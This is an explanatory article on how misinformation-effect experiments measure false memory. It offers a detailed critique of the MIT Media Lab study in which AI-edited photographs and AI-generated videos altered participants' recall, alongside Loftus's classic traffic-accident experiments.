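# The MIT Media Lab study of AI-edited photographs and false memory, compared with fifty years of misinformation-effect research

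## How experiments measure a false memory

In the misinformation effect, a person's memory of an event becomes less accurate after they encounter misleading information about it. For example, a witness sees a thief in a green jacket, reads in a report that it was brown, and later remembers brown. Psychologists began studying the effect in the early 1970s, partly because courts rely on eyewitnesses, and hundreds of experiments have reproduced it since. The misleading information was usually a sentence or a question, and sometimes a doctored photograph or video. In the last few years, experiments have also used generative AI, software that produces new text, images or video from a prompt or an existing file. The best-known is an MIT Media Lab experiment published in 2025, which used AI-edited photographs and AI-generated videos.

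The size of a misinformation effect depends a good deal on how experimenters measure it, so the choice of measure matters when asking whether AI makes the effect larger. Strictly, a false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen or happened differently, but experimenters often count any wrong answer about the detail they tested.

### From the event to the test

*The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes the standard procedure in three stages: people see an event, are given misinformation about it, and then try to recall what they saw. Thomas, Gordon and colleagues (2017) closely followed this procedure in *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility*. They showed 132 young adults a 42-minute episode of the television thriller *24* and told them to expect a memory test. In one scene, a terrorist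 knocks out a flight attendant with a hypodermic syringe.

Next, most participants played Tetris for 12 minutes, and everyone then spent 8 minutes on a short questionnaire and a vocabulary test. Psychologists call these filler tasks. They put time between the event and what follows, and stop people from going over the event in their heads.

Then the participants read a synopsis of the episode on a screen, at their own pace. The synopsis was the post-event information, a term that covers anything a person reads, hears or sees about an event after witnessing it, true or false. It contained 33 critical items, the details that the experimenters planned to test and could falsify. Some participants, for example, read the false detail that the terrorist used a chloroform rag. Each false detail was a plausible substitute for the real one, so readers could not tell from the story itself that it was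 false.

The test followed immediately and had 33 questions, including what the terrorist had used to knock out the flight attendant. Thomas and colleagues told people to answer only from the video, and the program did not let anyone skip a question.

Other experimenters vary nearly every part of this procedure. Sharma, Spearing and colleagues (2024), in *Distress reactions and susceptibility to misinformation for an analogue trauma event*, showed 243 people a film of a fatal car crash, under three minutes long, then played them a recorded "summary" containing false details. They told participants the study was about media, attention and mental health, and only 12 of the 199 people who came back for a second round of tests a week later had worked out its real purpose. Shao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-stage neural pattern similarity in the hippocampus predicts false memory*, used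 longer gaps, with three hours between the pictures and the written account and a day between the account and the test. Loftus and colleagues note that people accept misinformation more readily when it arrives long after the event, probably because they no longer notice that it conflicts with what they saw.

Studies also differ in how they test memory. In cued recall, people answer an open question in their own words. In a recognition test, they judge a statement true or false, or pick from a list. In the modified test, the list includes the original detail and a new one, but not the suggested one.

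### The comparison group

People forget and confuse things even when nobody misleads them, so a count of wrong answers means little without a comparison. Experiments compare those errors with the errors of a separate group of people or, more often, with the same people's errors on a separate set of details. Seven of the nine experiments in the systematic review *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?* used the second method.

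Sharma and colleagues wrote three versions of their summary, each with six of the 18 critical items false, six true and six left out. For example, one woman in the film dies of a broken neck. The first version said she hit the dashboard, the second correctly said she broke her neck, and the third left out the cause of death. The items rotated across the versions, so every item was false for some listeners, true for others and absent for the rest. This rotation, which psychologists call counterbalancing, prevents an unusually hard or easy item from biasing the result.

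In the consistent control, people hear the version that repeats the true detail before the test. In the neutral control, they hear the version that leaves the detail out, so they learn nothing about it between the event and the test. The choice of control matters because repeating the true detail reminds people of it, which improves their memory. Any gap between misled people and a consistent control therefore combines the harm from the false detail with the help from the true one.

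The results of Thomas and colleagues make it possible to separate the harm done by misinformation from the benefit of a correct reminder. Their participants answered 47% of questions correctly when the synopsis had misled them, 57% when it had been neutral and 81% when it had repeated the truth. Misinformation therefore lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with the neutral control. The apparent harm is 34 points compared with the consistent control, but 24 of those points are the benefit of the reminder. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern, with a smaller benefit from the reminder. Their statistical model for cued recall implies that a typical participant got about 42% of misled items right, 63% of neutral ones and 74% of consistent ones, so the apparent harm is 21 points against the neutral control and roughly 33 against the consistent one.

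Blank and Launay (2014), however, pooled 25 papers in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* and found no statistically significant relationship between the type of control and the size of the effect. The trend ran in the expected direction, and they concluded that any influence is not strong. But the experiments they compared also differed in their films, delays and tests, which makes a moderate influence hard to detect. Thomas and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues changed only the wording of the post-event account, so their results deserve more weight on this point.

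Both controls are legitimate, but they suit different questions. Researchers can use a neutral control to measure how much a false detail harms memory, and a consistent control to measure how much memory differs between readers of a true report and readers of a false one. Figures from experiments with different kinds of control are therefore not directly comparable.

### What a wrong answer can mean

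A participant in the *24* experiment who writes "chloroform rag" may recollect the rag, meaning that she can picture it over the flight attendant's face. She may instead believe there was a rag without recollecting it, because she read about one in the synopsis, which she has no reason to doubt. Or she may be guessing, because the program requires an answer before she can continue.

Belief and recollection can also differ in ordinary life. *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* gives the example of a first birthday, which most people are sure was celebrated but nobody remembers. Scoboria, Mazzoni, Kirsch and Relyea proposed that recollection is nested within belief, meaning that people generally believe what they remember but can also believe much that they do not remember. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* deals with the exceptions, people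 who still vividly remember something they know to be false.

The distinction between false beliefs and false memories can change a study's reported rate considerably. Implantation studies try to make people remember a whole event that never happened to them. Loftus and colleagues describe one from 2015 in which 70% of participants appeared to form a false memory of having committed a crime in adolescence. Other researchers later sorted the same reports by different criteria and classed 43% of participants as holding false beliefs and only 26% as having false memories.

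Guesses are easier to deal with because experimenters can estimate their number. Shao and colleagues gave people three options for each critical item, which were the original detail, the suggested one, and a third that nobody had mentioned. Misled participants chose the suggested detail 41% of the time and the third option 9% of the time. If people who guess wrongly pick either wrong option equally often, about 9 of the 41 percentage points are guesses and about 32 come from the misleading account. In the experiment by Thomas and colleagues, one group took the test before and after reading the synopsis. Before they read it, 5% of their answers happened to match a false detail it contained. Afterwards, they gave the suggested detail for 34% of the items on which the synopsis had misled them.

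Telling recollection from belief is harder, and most methods rely on asking participants. Some experimenters ask for a confidence rating, which helps to screen out guesses but does little to screen out beliefs, since people can be very confident of something they merely believe. Others ask whether a person "remembers" the detail or just "knows" it, one of several refinements that *False memories in forensic psychology* lists. Still others ask where the detail came from.

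That last question is about source monitoring, which means working out where a remembered detail came from, such as the event itself or a later account. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives the everyday example of deciding whether you took your medication or only thought about taking it. Failures of source monitoring are one of the main explanations of the misinformation effect. Under this explanation, the participant who pictures the chloroform rag has a real memory, formed while she was reading, but mistakenly attributes it to the video.

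Sharma and colleagues tested this directly by listing true and false details and asking whether each had come from the video, the summary, both or neither. When the summary had contained a false detail, people correctly traced it to the summary alone only 22% of the time and said it had been in both 33% of the time. But they also said "both" for 19% of the false details they had never heard and for 55% of the true details that had appeared only in the video. Sharma and colleagues suspect that "both" felt like the safe answer. The 14-point gap between 33% and 19% is therefore a better guide to how the misinformation affected memory of the video than the 33% alone.

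Experimenters also choose whether to count how often people lose the original detail or how often they report the suggested one, and one measure can change without the other. In the experiment by Thomas and colleagues, 44 people read the synopsis without an earlier test or underlining of the critical details. Their accuracy on misleading items did not differ significantly from their accuracy on neutral ones, but they gave the suggested detail for 23% of the misleading items. For this group, the false details seem mostly to have replaced other wrong answers. Blank and Launay kept the two counts separate for this reason. In the experiments without any warning about misinformation, they found a larger average effect on reports of the suggested detail than on memory for the original.

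### Four ways to state an effect

The simplest measure is the difference in percentage points. If 10% of people make an error without misinformation and 20% make it with misinformation, the difference is 10 points. A second measure is the ratio of the two percentages. In this example it is 2, so a reporter could fairly write that misinformation doubled the errors.

If people remember a detail badly, errors might rise from 40% to 50%. The difference is again 10 percentage points, or ten more people in every hundred, but the ratio is only 1.25. The ratio is smaller because the starting level is higher, even if the misinformation is the same. An experiment with a very memorable event can therefore produce a large ratio from a few extra errors. The ratio also depends on whether one counts errors or correct answers. In the first example, errors double, while correct answers fall from 90% to 80%,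 a drop of about a ninth.

The odds ratio avoids that last problem. The odds of an outcome are the share of cases in which it happens divided by the share in which it does not, and the odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in the other. In Blank and Launay's example, 80% of answers are correct in the control condition and 60% in the misled one, so the odds are 80/20 = 4 and 60/40 = 1.5, and the odds ratio is 4/1.5 = 2.67. A value of 1 means no effect, and Blank and Launay treat values above 3 as large. The odds ratios for the invented examples are 2.25 and 1.5, whichever outcome one counts. An odds ratio can be misread as a ratio of percentages. Sharma and colleagues report that the odds of a correct answer were 4.06 times as high on consistent items as on misled ones, but the percentages of correct answers were roughly 74% and 42%, so there were not four times as many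 correct answers.

The following figures put the invented examples beside the results of Thomas and colleagues, converted from correct answers to errors.

| Comparison | Errors without misinformation | Errors with misinformation | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, well-remembered detail | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| Invented, badly remembered detail | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 1.25 | 1.5 |
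| Thomas and colleagues, neutral control | 43% | 53% | 10 points | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Thomas and colleagues, consistent control | 19% | 53% | 34 points | 2.8 | 4.8 |

The fourth measure, Cohen's d, compares average scores and takes account of how much people differ from one another:

d = (M1 − M2) / √((s1² + s2²) / 2)

M1 and M2 are the average scores in the two conditions, and s1 and s2 are the standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around each average. If the averages are 10 points apart and the standard deviation is 20 points in both conditions, d is 0.5. If the standard deviation is 10 points instead, the same gap gives a d of 1. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

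Because d depends on the spread of scores, it also depends on the length of the test. Luck strongly affects a person's score on a handful of questions. A longer test averages out some of that luck, which narrows the spread and raises d. Thomas and colleagues asked 33 questions and report a d of 0.49 between neutral and misleading items. Shao and colleagues asked 24 questions about each of eight events and report a d of 1.44 for correct answers between their neutral and misled groups. Test length may explain part of that difference, along with the longer delays. In both experiments, the true reminder changed scores more than the false detail did, with a d between consistent and neutral conditions of 1.42 for Thomas and colleagues and 2.25 for Shao and colleagues.

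*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 studies from 1975 to 2025 with 59,079 participants, provides the broadest available estimate of the effect. It puts the average effect on accuracy at 0.735 in Hedges' g, which is nearly the same as d but includes a correction for small samples. Around 92% of the variation in the results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error, so a new result well above or below 0.735 would not be unusual. Effects also tended to be larger where the comparison condition was more accurate. That could be because people who remember an event well have more accurate memories for misinformation to distort. Consistent controls could also explain part of the pattern, because they raise accuracy in the comparison condition and so widen the gap.

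## The MIT Media Lab photograph experiment

On 15 October 2026 the Washington Post reported that AI-edited photographs had distorted people's memories in an experiment at the MIT Media Lab. Other outlets retold the story within days, and some assumed the experiment was new. Leong (2026), in *MIT Study Finds AI Distorts Human Memories While Boosting Overconfidence*, called the study recent. A machine-written Chinese brief from DoNews, *研究证实AI篡改图像可植入虚假记忆* (2026), dated the experiment to October 2026.

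By then the experiment was at least two years old. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) posted a preprint about it online in September 2024, titled *Synthetic Human Memories*. They published the final version (2025) under the same title on 25 April 2025 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction held that year in Yokohama. The MIT Media Lab also lists earlier press coverage of the work in a New Scientist article from September 2024 and a Bloomberg column from August 2025.

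Judging by their details, the 2026 reports almost certainly describe the same experiment. IT之家's *研究发现：AI可篡改人类记忆，植入从未发生的虚假事件* (2026), a long Chinese retelling of the Post article, describes researchers showing 200 people 24 ordinary photographs, including a wedding, a city street and a race. Both numbers match the paper, as do the altered facial expressions and the added soldiers. However, in the retelling the edits add signs of climate change, whereas the researchers had removed them by erasing melted ice from a photograph.

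The paper has five authors. Pat Pataranutaporn, Samantha Chan and Pattie Maes worked at the Media Lab, Chayapatr Archiwaranguprok at the University of the Thai Chamber of Commerce, and Elizabeth Loftus at the University of California, Irvine. Loftus ran some of the first misinformation experiments in the 1970s, and the new experiment follows the standard procedure, with photographs in place of the event participants witness.

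### What the participants saw and did

The researchers recruited 200 US residents, aged 20 to 73, through the online panel CloudResearch. They told participants that they would be testing a photo filter by looking at some pictures, then at "filtered" versions, and then giving "feedback" on the filter. They mentioned in the consent form that the study might involve deception.

Participants first had two minutes to look through 24 photographs, an average of five seconds each, and could flip back and forth as they would on Instagram. The set mixed everyday scenes with news and documentary pictures, such as politicians shaking hands and a portrait of an astronaut. Participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes as a filler task.

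The second viewing differed between four randomly assigned groups of about 50 people. The control group saw the same 24 photographs again. Another group saw the set after the researchers had altered 12 of the photographs with the AI tools in Adobe Photoshop. The other two groups watched five-second videos that Luma's AI video generator, Dream Machine, had made from still pictures. One group saw videos of the original photographs, and the other saw videos of the set with the 12 edits. The averages in the preprint are consistent with 49 people in the control group and 51 in the group that saw edited photographs.

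Some edits changed people, altering a woman's expression, a runner's ethnicity, or the gender of someone in a group. Others changed the surroundings, such as the time of day or the objects in a scene. The researchers added a stop sign to one photograph and a military vehicle to another, and removed military uniforms from a third. All four groups saw a label on the second set, but nobody told them what had changed. The researchers give the label's wording as "AI-enhanced image" in one place and "enhanced image" in another.

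The memory test followed immediately, with one question for each photograph. Above each question was a copy of the photograph with the relevant detail masked, so people could recognize the picture without seeing the answer. One question was whether they remembered seeing the bride smiling, and another was whether they remembered a military vehicle. They could answer "agree", "disagree" or "unsure", and they rated their confidence from 1 (extremely lacking confidence) to 7 (extremely confident). Pataranutaporn and colleagues counted every wrong answer as a false memory.

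The critical items came from the 12 edited photographs. Nobody saw false edits of the other 12, so those served as a check on whether the groups were comparable. The four groups did not differ significantly in false answers, correct answers or confidence on these photographs, which suggests that they remembered pictures about equally well and that any difference on the critical items comes from the second viewing.

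### False answers on the edited photographs

The results for the 12 critical items were as follows.

| Second viewing | False answers | Unsure | Correct answers | Confidence in false answers (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs (control) | 18.9% | 15.0% | 66.2% | 4.54 |
| AI-edited photographs | 31.4% | 14.7% | 53.9% | 5.03 |
| AI videos of the originals | 23.7% | 18.2% | 58.2% | 4.38 |
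| AI videos of the edited photographs | 38.7% | 17.5% | 43.8% | 5.41 |

The main figure in the abstracts of both the preprint and the conference paper is 2.05, the ratio of the false-answer rate after videos of edited photographs (38.7%) to the rate in the control group (18.9%). People in the control group gave an average of 2.3 false answers out of 12. The edited photographs raised that average to 3.8, and the videos of edited photographs raised it to 4.6.

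Both increases are statistically significant. For edited photographs, the measured increase was 12.5 percentage points, and the standard deviations in the preprint imply that the true increase is probably between about 6 and 19. For videos of edited photographs, the measured increase was 19.8 points, and the true increase is probably between about 13 and 26. There is little doubt that the second viewing affected people's answers, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

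The effect of the videos is less clear. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that turning edited photographs into videos amplifies the distortion, but they report no significant difference in false answers between people who saw the edited photographs and people who saw videos made from them. They also report none between people who saw videos made from the original photographs and the control group. They did report that correct answers were significantly lower among people who saw videos of the edited photographs (43.8%) than among people who saw the edited photographs themselves (53.9%).

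Because the design crosses two factors, editing and animation, it allows a better estimate of their effects than these separate comparisons. Editing raised false answers by 12.5 points for still pictures and 15.0 for animated ones, an average of 13.8. Animation raised them by 4.8 points for original pictures and 7.3 for edited ones, an average of 6.0, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 11. So animation probably increased false answers, but by less than half as much as editing. This may be because a program animating a still photograph has to invent the movement, and could introduce unintended false details. However, animation made no significant difference on the 12 check photographs, where it should have had a similar effect.

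### How confident people were

The press emphasized participants' confidence. Yildirim (2026), in *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say*, wrote that people who had viewed the AI-altered images were "overly confident" in their false recollections. In IT之家's retelling, Maes describes these people as more confident in their false memories. InternetUA's *ШІ здатний змінювати спогади людей* (2026), a third-hand Ukrainian retelling, went further and called their confidence "absolute".

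People who watched videos of edited photographs had the highest average confidence, 5.41 out of 7, between "somewhat confident" and "very confident". This was significantly higher than the average in each of the other three groups. The press, however, described people who had looked at edited photographs, and the researchers report no significant difference between that group and the control group (5.03 against 4.54). The results therefore support the claim for the videos but show only a suggestive trend for the photographs.

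Even for the videos, the evidence on confidence is weaker than the evidence on false answers, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.024. Pataranutaporn and colleagues name one correction for multiple comparisons in their methods and a more lenient one in their results, which could matter for differences this close to the threshold. The ratio they quote, 1.19, also means little because it depends on where the scale starts. If the same seven points were numbered from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the ratio would be 1.25. The difference of 0.9 scale points is easier to interpret.

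Whether people were overconfident is a separate matter, because it depends on how their confidence in false answers compares with their confidence in correct ones. The preprint contains enough figures for a rough estimate. The researchers gave each person a weighted score, which adds up the confidence ratings of the correct answers and subtracts those of the false ones. In the control group the average score was 32.1, and people gave 7.94 correct and 2.27 false answers on average. Their confidence in a correct answer must then have been about

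(32.1 + 2.27 × 4.54) / 7.94 ≈ 5.3

The same calculation gives 5.3 or 5.4 for each of the other groups. People in the control group were therefore about 0.8 points less sure of their false answers than of their correct ones. The gap was about 0.3 points for people who saw edited photographs, and it disappeared for those who saw videos of edited photographs. This is more worrying than a high average alone. Doubt normally gives people some warning that they may be remembering wrongly, and the people who watched the videos seem to have lost that warning.

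The confidence averages are hard to interpret, though, because someone who gives no false answers has no confidence in false answers to average. Pataranutaporn and colleagues do not explain how they handled such people, who were probably most common in the control group. If they entered them as zeros, the control average would be too low and the difference between the groups too large. The standard deviations are consistent with this, at 2.04 for the control group and 2.22 for videos of the originals, but only 1.09 for edited photographs and 1.45 for videos of the edited photographs. The same pattern could also arise without any added zeros, since an average over one or two false answers varies more than an average over four or five.

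### Differences between edits

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also broke down the false answers by whether the edit had changed people, objects or surroundings, with three photographs in each category. They treated this breakdown as exploratory and did not test the differences. It leaves out three of the 12 edited photographs. The last row gives the averages for those three, calculated by subtracting the other nine from the totals.

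| What the edit changed | Same photographs | Edited photographs | Videos of the originals | Videos of the edited photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.0% | 41.8% | 24.0% | 45.3% |
| Objects | 15.6% | 20.9% | 18.7% | 36.7% |
| Surroundings | 9.5% | 24.8% | 16.0% | 33.3% |
| Three remaining photographs | 31.3% | 37.9% | 36.0% | 39.3% |

In the preprint, the researchers report that false memories of edited surroundings were 2.2 times as common in the group that watched videos of edited photographs as in the control group. Their averages, 33.3% and 9.5%, give a ratio of 3.5. The correct ratio for still photographs with edited people is 2.2 (41.8% to 19.0%), so the researchers may have copied that number by mistake.

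The researchers compared ratios and concluded that memory for surroundings is the most vulnerable to AI edits and that details of people are less susceptible to additional distortion. In percentage points, however, the largest increase was for people. The group shown videos of edited photographs gave more false answers than the control group by 26 points for people, 24 for surroundings and 21 for objects. For still photographs the differences were 23, 15 and 5 points. Surroundings have the largest ratio mainly because the control group rarely got them wrong. Only 9.5% of its answers about surroundings were false, which is 14 answers from 49 people. Neither ranking is very reliable, because there were so few photographs of each kind that a single striking edit could produce either one.

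The last row matters more for the overall result. Nearly a third of the control group's answers about those three photographs were already false, and neither the edited photographs nor their videos added more than about 8 points. The size of the effect seems to depend a lot on the picture and the question. The researchers' statistical tests account for differences between people but not between pictures, so another 12 edits could easily produce a noticeably larger or smaller average. Pataranutaporn and colleagues list the small number of images as a limitation. However, they found significant differences between the groups for everyday scenes, news pictures and documentary pictures alike, so the effect does not come from only one kind of subject matter.

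### The result for age

The researchers also used a regression, a model that relates the number of false answers to several traits at once. Older participants gave significantly fewer false answers, with each additional year of age associated with 0.031 fewer. Familiarity with AI filters, education, gender, self-rated memory and distrust of official information showed no significant relationship.

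The researchers describe this age effect as small, and a ten-year difference in age accounts for only 0.3 answers. Between the youngest and oldest participants, however, the difference would be 1.6 answers, about as many as the edited photographs added.

The direction of the age effect is surprising, because Loftus and colleagues conclude from earlier research that older adults accept misinformation more readily than young adults, probably because they have fewer cognitive resources. The MIT result does not directly contradict this, since the sample's average age was 38 and it cannot have included many elderly people. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that younger people may trust AI-filtered media more because they see more of it, but familiarity with AI filters made no significant difference in their model.

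Younger participants may simply have looked at the photographs less carefully. The model relates age to false answers of every kind, including errors unrelated to the edits, and has no term for whether the edits affected younger people more. Age was also the only one of eight coefficients to reach significance, and a p-value of 0.01 in one of eight tests is not strong evidence.

### How much of the effect is false memory

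The control group saw the true photographs twice, which makes it a consistent control. The 12.5-point gap between it and the group that saw edited photographs therefore includes the benefit of a second look at the originals. Without a neutral control, the size of that benefit is unknown. In text experiments, the harm from misinformation alone made up about 30% of the corresponding gap for Thomas and colleagues and about 65% for Sharma and colleagues. The same shares here would be about 4 and 8 of the 12.5 points. This is only an illustration, because a second look at a photograph may help memory more or less than a second reading of a sentence.

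Another problem is that the researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory. The control group saw no false details but still gave false answers 18.9% of the time, three fifths of the rate among people who saw edited photographs. The "unsure" option should have kept some guesses out of the count, but it does not separate recollection from belief. Participants had been led to expect a filter, and filters do not normally add a stop sign or change a stranger's gender. Someone who could not recall whether the bride had smiled could reasonably have inferred the answer from the second photograph. That person would hold a false belief about the first photograph but might have no memory of a smile. The researchers could have asked people which set a detail came from, as Sharma and colleagues did with their film and summary, but they did not.

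The wording of the questions adds to the doubt. The questionnaire began with an instruction to answer about the original images, but only the first two of the 24 questions repeated the word "original". The question about the military vehicle, for example, was just whether participants remembered seeing one "in the picture". By then most of them had seen two versions of that picture, and some may have answered correctly about the more recent one.

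"False memory" is an odd name for some of the errors, because the researchers balanced questions about details they had added with questions about details they had removed. A person who sees a man in uniform, then sees an edited image of him without it, and later denies having seen a uniform has failed to report a real detail. The edit caused that failure, so it is a misinformation effect, but the person need not have remembered anything that was not there.

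The timing, by contrast, probably made false memories less likely. People saw the edited photographs only a few minutes after the originals, so they had a fairly fresh memory to check the edits against. They also saw each edit only once. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure would strengthen the effect, and Loftus and colleagues describe an experiment in which people accepted misinformation more often after meeting it three times than after meeting it once. Someone who first sees an altered holiday photograph years later, and then keeps seeing it on their phone, might be more vulnerable than the people in this study. But the test came immediately after the edits, so the experiment can't show whether the errors would last even until the next day. Pataranutaporn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how long the false memories persist.

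### The label and the role of AI

In the Bloomberg column *AI doesn’t just lie — it can make you believe it*, Flam writes that the manipulation occurs even when people know they are looking at AI-generated text and images. Pataranutaporn and colleagues infer that passive labels may not be enough to protect memory. Their experiment shows that the effect can occur with a label in view, but not whether the label helped, because no group saw the edits without one. The label's word, "enhanced", also understates the edits. It suggests better colours or sharper focus, and gives far less warning than a direct statement that some details are false, which other researchers have tried.

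The main question the experiment leaves open is how much AI contributed to the result. In a summary of this study and two related chatbot studies, the MIT Media Lab says AI systems have an "unprecedented capacity" to distort human memory. To support that claim, researchers would need to compare AI with another method, but no group in this experiment saw edits made by hand or read the same false details in a written account. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also believed they were the first to study manipulated video and false memory, although psychologists had used doctored video in memory experiments long before generative AI.

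The study's better argument for the importance of AI is that more people will encounter altered pictures of things they have seen. Researchers who wanted to mislead people with pictures used to alter each one by hand, but anyone with a recent phone can now remove a person from a photograph in a few steps, and some cameras alter pictures automatically. This doesn't show that an altered picture does more damage because AI made it. A skilled retoucher could have put the same military vehicle into the same photograph, and nothing in these results suggests that people would have been less likely to remember it.

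## Loftus's traffic experiments and the dispute over what they show

In the experiments that made the misinformation effect well known, Elizabeth Loftus put false details into the wording of questions rather than into pictures. Loftus and colleagues recall in their 2025 review that she had been studying memory for words and general knowledge, wanted to do more practical work, and turned to eyewitnesses because she was interested in the law. She described her early results in *Psychology Today* in 1974, and lawyers who read the article began asking her and other psychologists to testify about memory in their cases.

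Few researchers dispute the results, but they disagree about whether misinformation damages the memory of an event or only changes what people say about it. The answer matters in court because better questioning might recover the true detail if it survives in memory, but not if the false detail has replaced it.

### A verb and some broken glass

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked after each one how fast the cars had been going. The students were split into five groups of nine, and each group's question used a different verb for the collision. The average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour for students asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, 39.3 for "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted".

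The students were poor judges of speed. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the students' estimates averaged 37.7 miles per hour for a crash at 20 and 36.1 for one of the two crashes at 40. Someone with so little idea of the speed might well take the verb as a hint, without remembering the accident any differently. Loftus and Palmer raised this possibility themselves and designed another experiment to look for a change in memory.

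Loftus and Palmer showed 150 students a film, less than a minute long, that included a four-second crash involving several cars. They asked 50 of the students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, asked another 50 the same question with "hit", and asked the rest nothing about speed. A week later, without showing the film again, they asked everyone whether they had seen any broken glass, though there was none in the film. In the "smashed" group, 16 of the 50 students said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group not asked about speed.

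The difference between "smashed" and "hit" is 18 percentage points, but with groups this small the true difference could plausibly be from about 2 to 34 points. The higher speed estimates explain only part of the difference. Among students who had estimated between 6 and 10 miles per hour, for example, 27% of those who read "smashed" reported glass, compared with 9% of those who read "hit".

Loftus and Palmer proposed that what people see and what they learn afterwards merge over time into a single memory, until they can no longer tell which details came from which source. That fits the result, but so does a simpler explanation. The question never mentioned glass, so the students must have supplied it themselves. Nobody asked them whether they could picture it, and a student who remembered a "smash" could reasonably have inferred that there was some.

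### The stop sign and the yield sign

In later experiments, Loftus named the false detail but put it in a question about something else. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, used 30 colour slides of a red Datsun that turns right at an intersection and knocks down a pedestrian. In one slide, half the participants saw the car waiting at a stop sign and the rest saw it at a yield sign. Participants then answered 20 questions about the accident. The seventeenth was whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the stop sign or, in the other version, at the yield sign. Because the question was about the passing car, people had little reason to check whether the sign was right.

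In a pilot with 129 people, the researchers showed the two critical slides at different points in the test and asked whether each was familiar. Misled people said yes 71% of the time to the slide they had seen and 70% of the time to the other one. But most people, even those who had not been misled, said yes to whichever slide came first in the test, so from then on the researchers showed the two slides side by side and asked people to pick the one they had seen before.

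After reading an unrelated story for 20 minutes, 195 students took this forced-choice test. Those whose questionnaire had named the right sign chose correctly 75% of the time, compared with 41% for those whose questionnaire had named the wrong one. Forgetting alone can't explain the 41%, because students who had merely forgotten the sign would have guessed and been right about 50% of the time.

The 34-point gap is the paper's best-known figure, but it comes from a comparison with a control group that received consistent information, so it includes the benefit of a correct reminder. Loftus and colleagues also ran experiments with a neutral control.

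| Experiment | Correct after a true detail | Correct after no detail | Correct after a false detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 students, traffic sign | 75% | not included | 41% |
| 90 people, traffic sign | 70% | 63% | 43% |
| 80 people, four objects | not included | 71% | 55% |

In the experiment with 90 people, the neutral question said only that the car had stopped at the intersection. Misleading information lowered accuracy by 20 points compared with this control, but each group had just 30 people, so the gap could be due to chance. The result from the experiment with 80 people is more reliable. They watched a different accident, in which a reversing car hits a man eating an apple, and then read a description supposedly written by another viewer. The description misreported some of four objects, for example replacing a pair of skis against a tree with a shovel. This lowered accuracy by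 about 15 points.

Loftus and colleagues suspected that the effect was smaller here because the shovel a reader imagines may not look like the one in the test slide, whereas stop signs all look alike. If they were right, seeing a false detail in a picture could mislead people more than reading about it, at least when the test also uses pictures.

The largest experiment, with 648 students, varied the timing. Students took the forced-choice test immediately or after 20 minutes, one day, two days or a week, and answered the questionnaire either straight after the slides or just before the test. Those who read nothing about the sign scored up to 87% when tested immediately but fell to chance within two days. Averaged over the four delays, misled students got 46% right if they read the false detail straight after the slides and 31.5% if they read it just before the test. In the latter group, accuracy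 kept falling as the delay grew.

People were generally more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, but those who encountered the false sign just before the test were more confident in their wrong ones. The MIT participants who watched videos of edited photographs also lacked the usual gap in confidence between right and wrong answers.

The false detail might have changed people's answers without changing their memory. One possibility Loftus and colleagues considered was that people remembered the sign they had seen but chose the other one to please the experimenter. To check this, the researchers told the 90 participants at the end that the questionnaire might have misled them, then asked which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled people who had chosen the wrong sign, only two answered both questions correctly, so deliberate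 compliance seems to have been rare.

The other possibility was that people had never noticed the sign. Another 90 people saw the slides and then filled in details on a sketch of the scene, and 45% drew or named the correct sign. When the sketch included a car near the intersection, which drew attention to that spot, the figure was 60% for the stop sign and 52% for the yield sign. Loftus and colleagues concluded that at least half of the viewers had stored the sign, so up to half may not have.

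### How errors can rise without any change in memory

In 1985 the psychologists McCloskey and Zaragoza argued that people with no memory of the sign could account for the whole result. As an invented example, suppose two groups of 100 people see a man use a hammer, and 50 people in each group remember it. In the control group, the other 50 guess between a hammer and a screwdriver, and 25 are right, so 75% of the group answers correctly. The misled group reads that the tool was a screwdriver. The 50 who remember the hammer still choose it. Of the other 50, 30 remember reading about a screwdriver, have no reason to doubt it, and choose it. The other 20 guess, and 10 are right. Only 60% of this group answers correctly, although the misinformation has not changed anyone's memory of the hammer.

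The same arithmetic works for the real experiments. In the 1978 study with 90 people, 63% of the neutral group chose the right sign, which would happen if about 27% remembered it and the rest guessed. If all the others had accepted the false sign, the misled group's accuracy would have been 27%. It was 43%, so the result doesn't require any damage to memory. The tests given after two days or more make this clearer. By then, people who had read nothing about the sign were choosing at chance, so there was almost no usable memory of it to damage, yet late misinformation still pushed accuracy well below chance.

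McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore devised the modified test, which leaves out the suggested detail. In the invented example, people choose between a hammer and a wrench. The 30 who would have picked the screwdriver have to guess, like their counterparts in the control group, so both groups score 75%. If misled people still do worse, they must have lost some of their ability to remember the hammer. The main explanations of the effect lead to different predictions.

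| Explanation | The original detail | Misled people on the modified test |
|---|---|---|
| Alteration | The false detail has replaced it | Less accurate |
| Blocking | Memory still holds it, but the false detail makes it harder to retrieve | Less accurate, or slower |
| Gap filling | The person never stored it, or had already forgotten it | As accurate as the control group |
| Misattribution | It may be intact, but the person believes they also saw the false detail | As accurate as the control group |
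| Deference | It is intact, but the person trusts the later account more or wants to please | As accurate as the control group |

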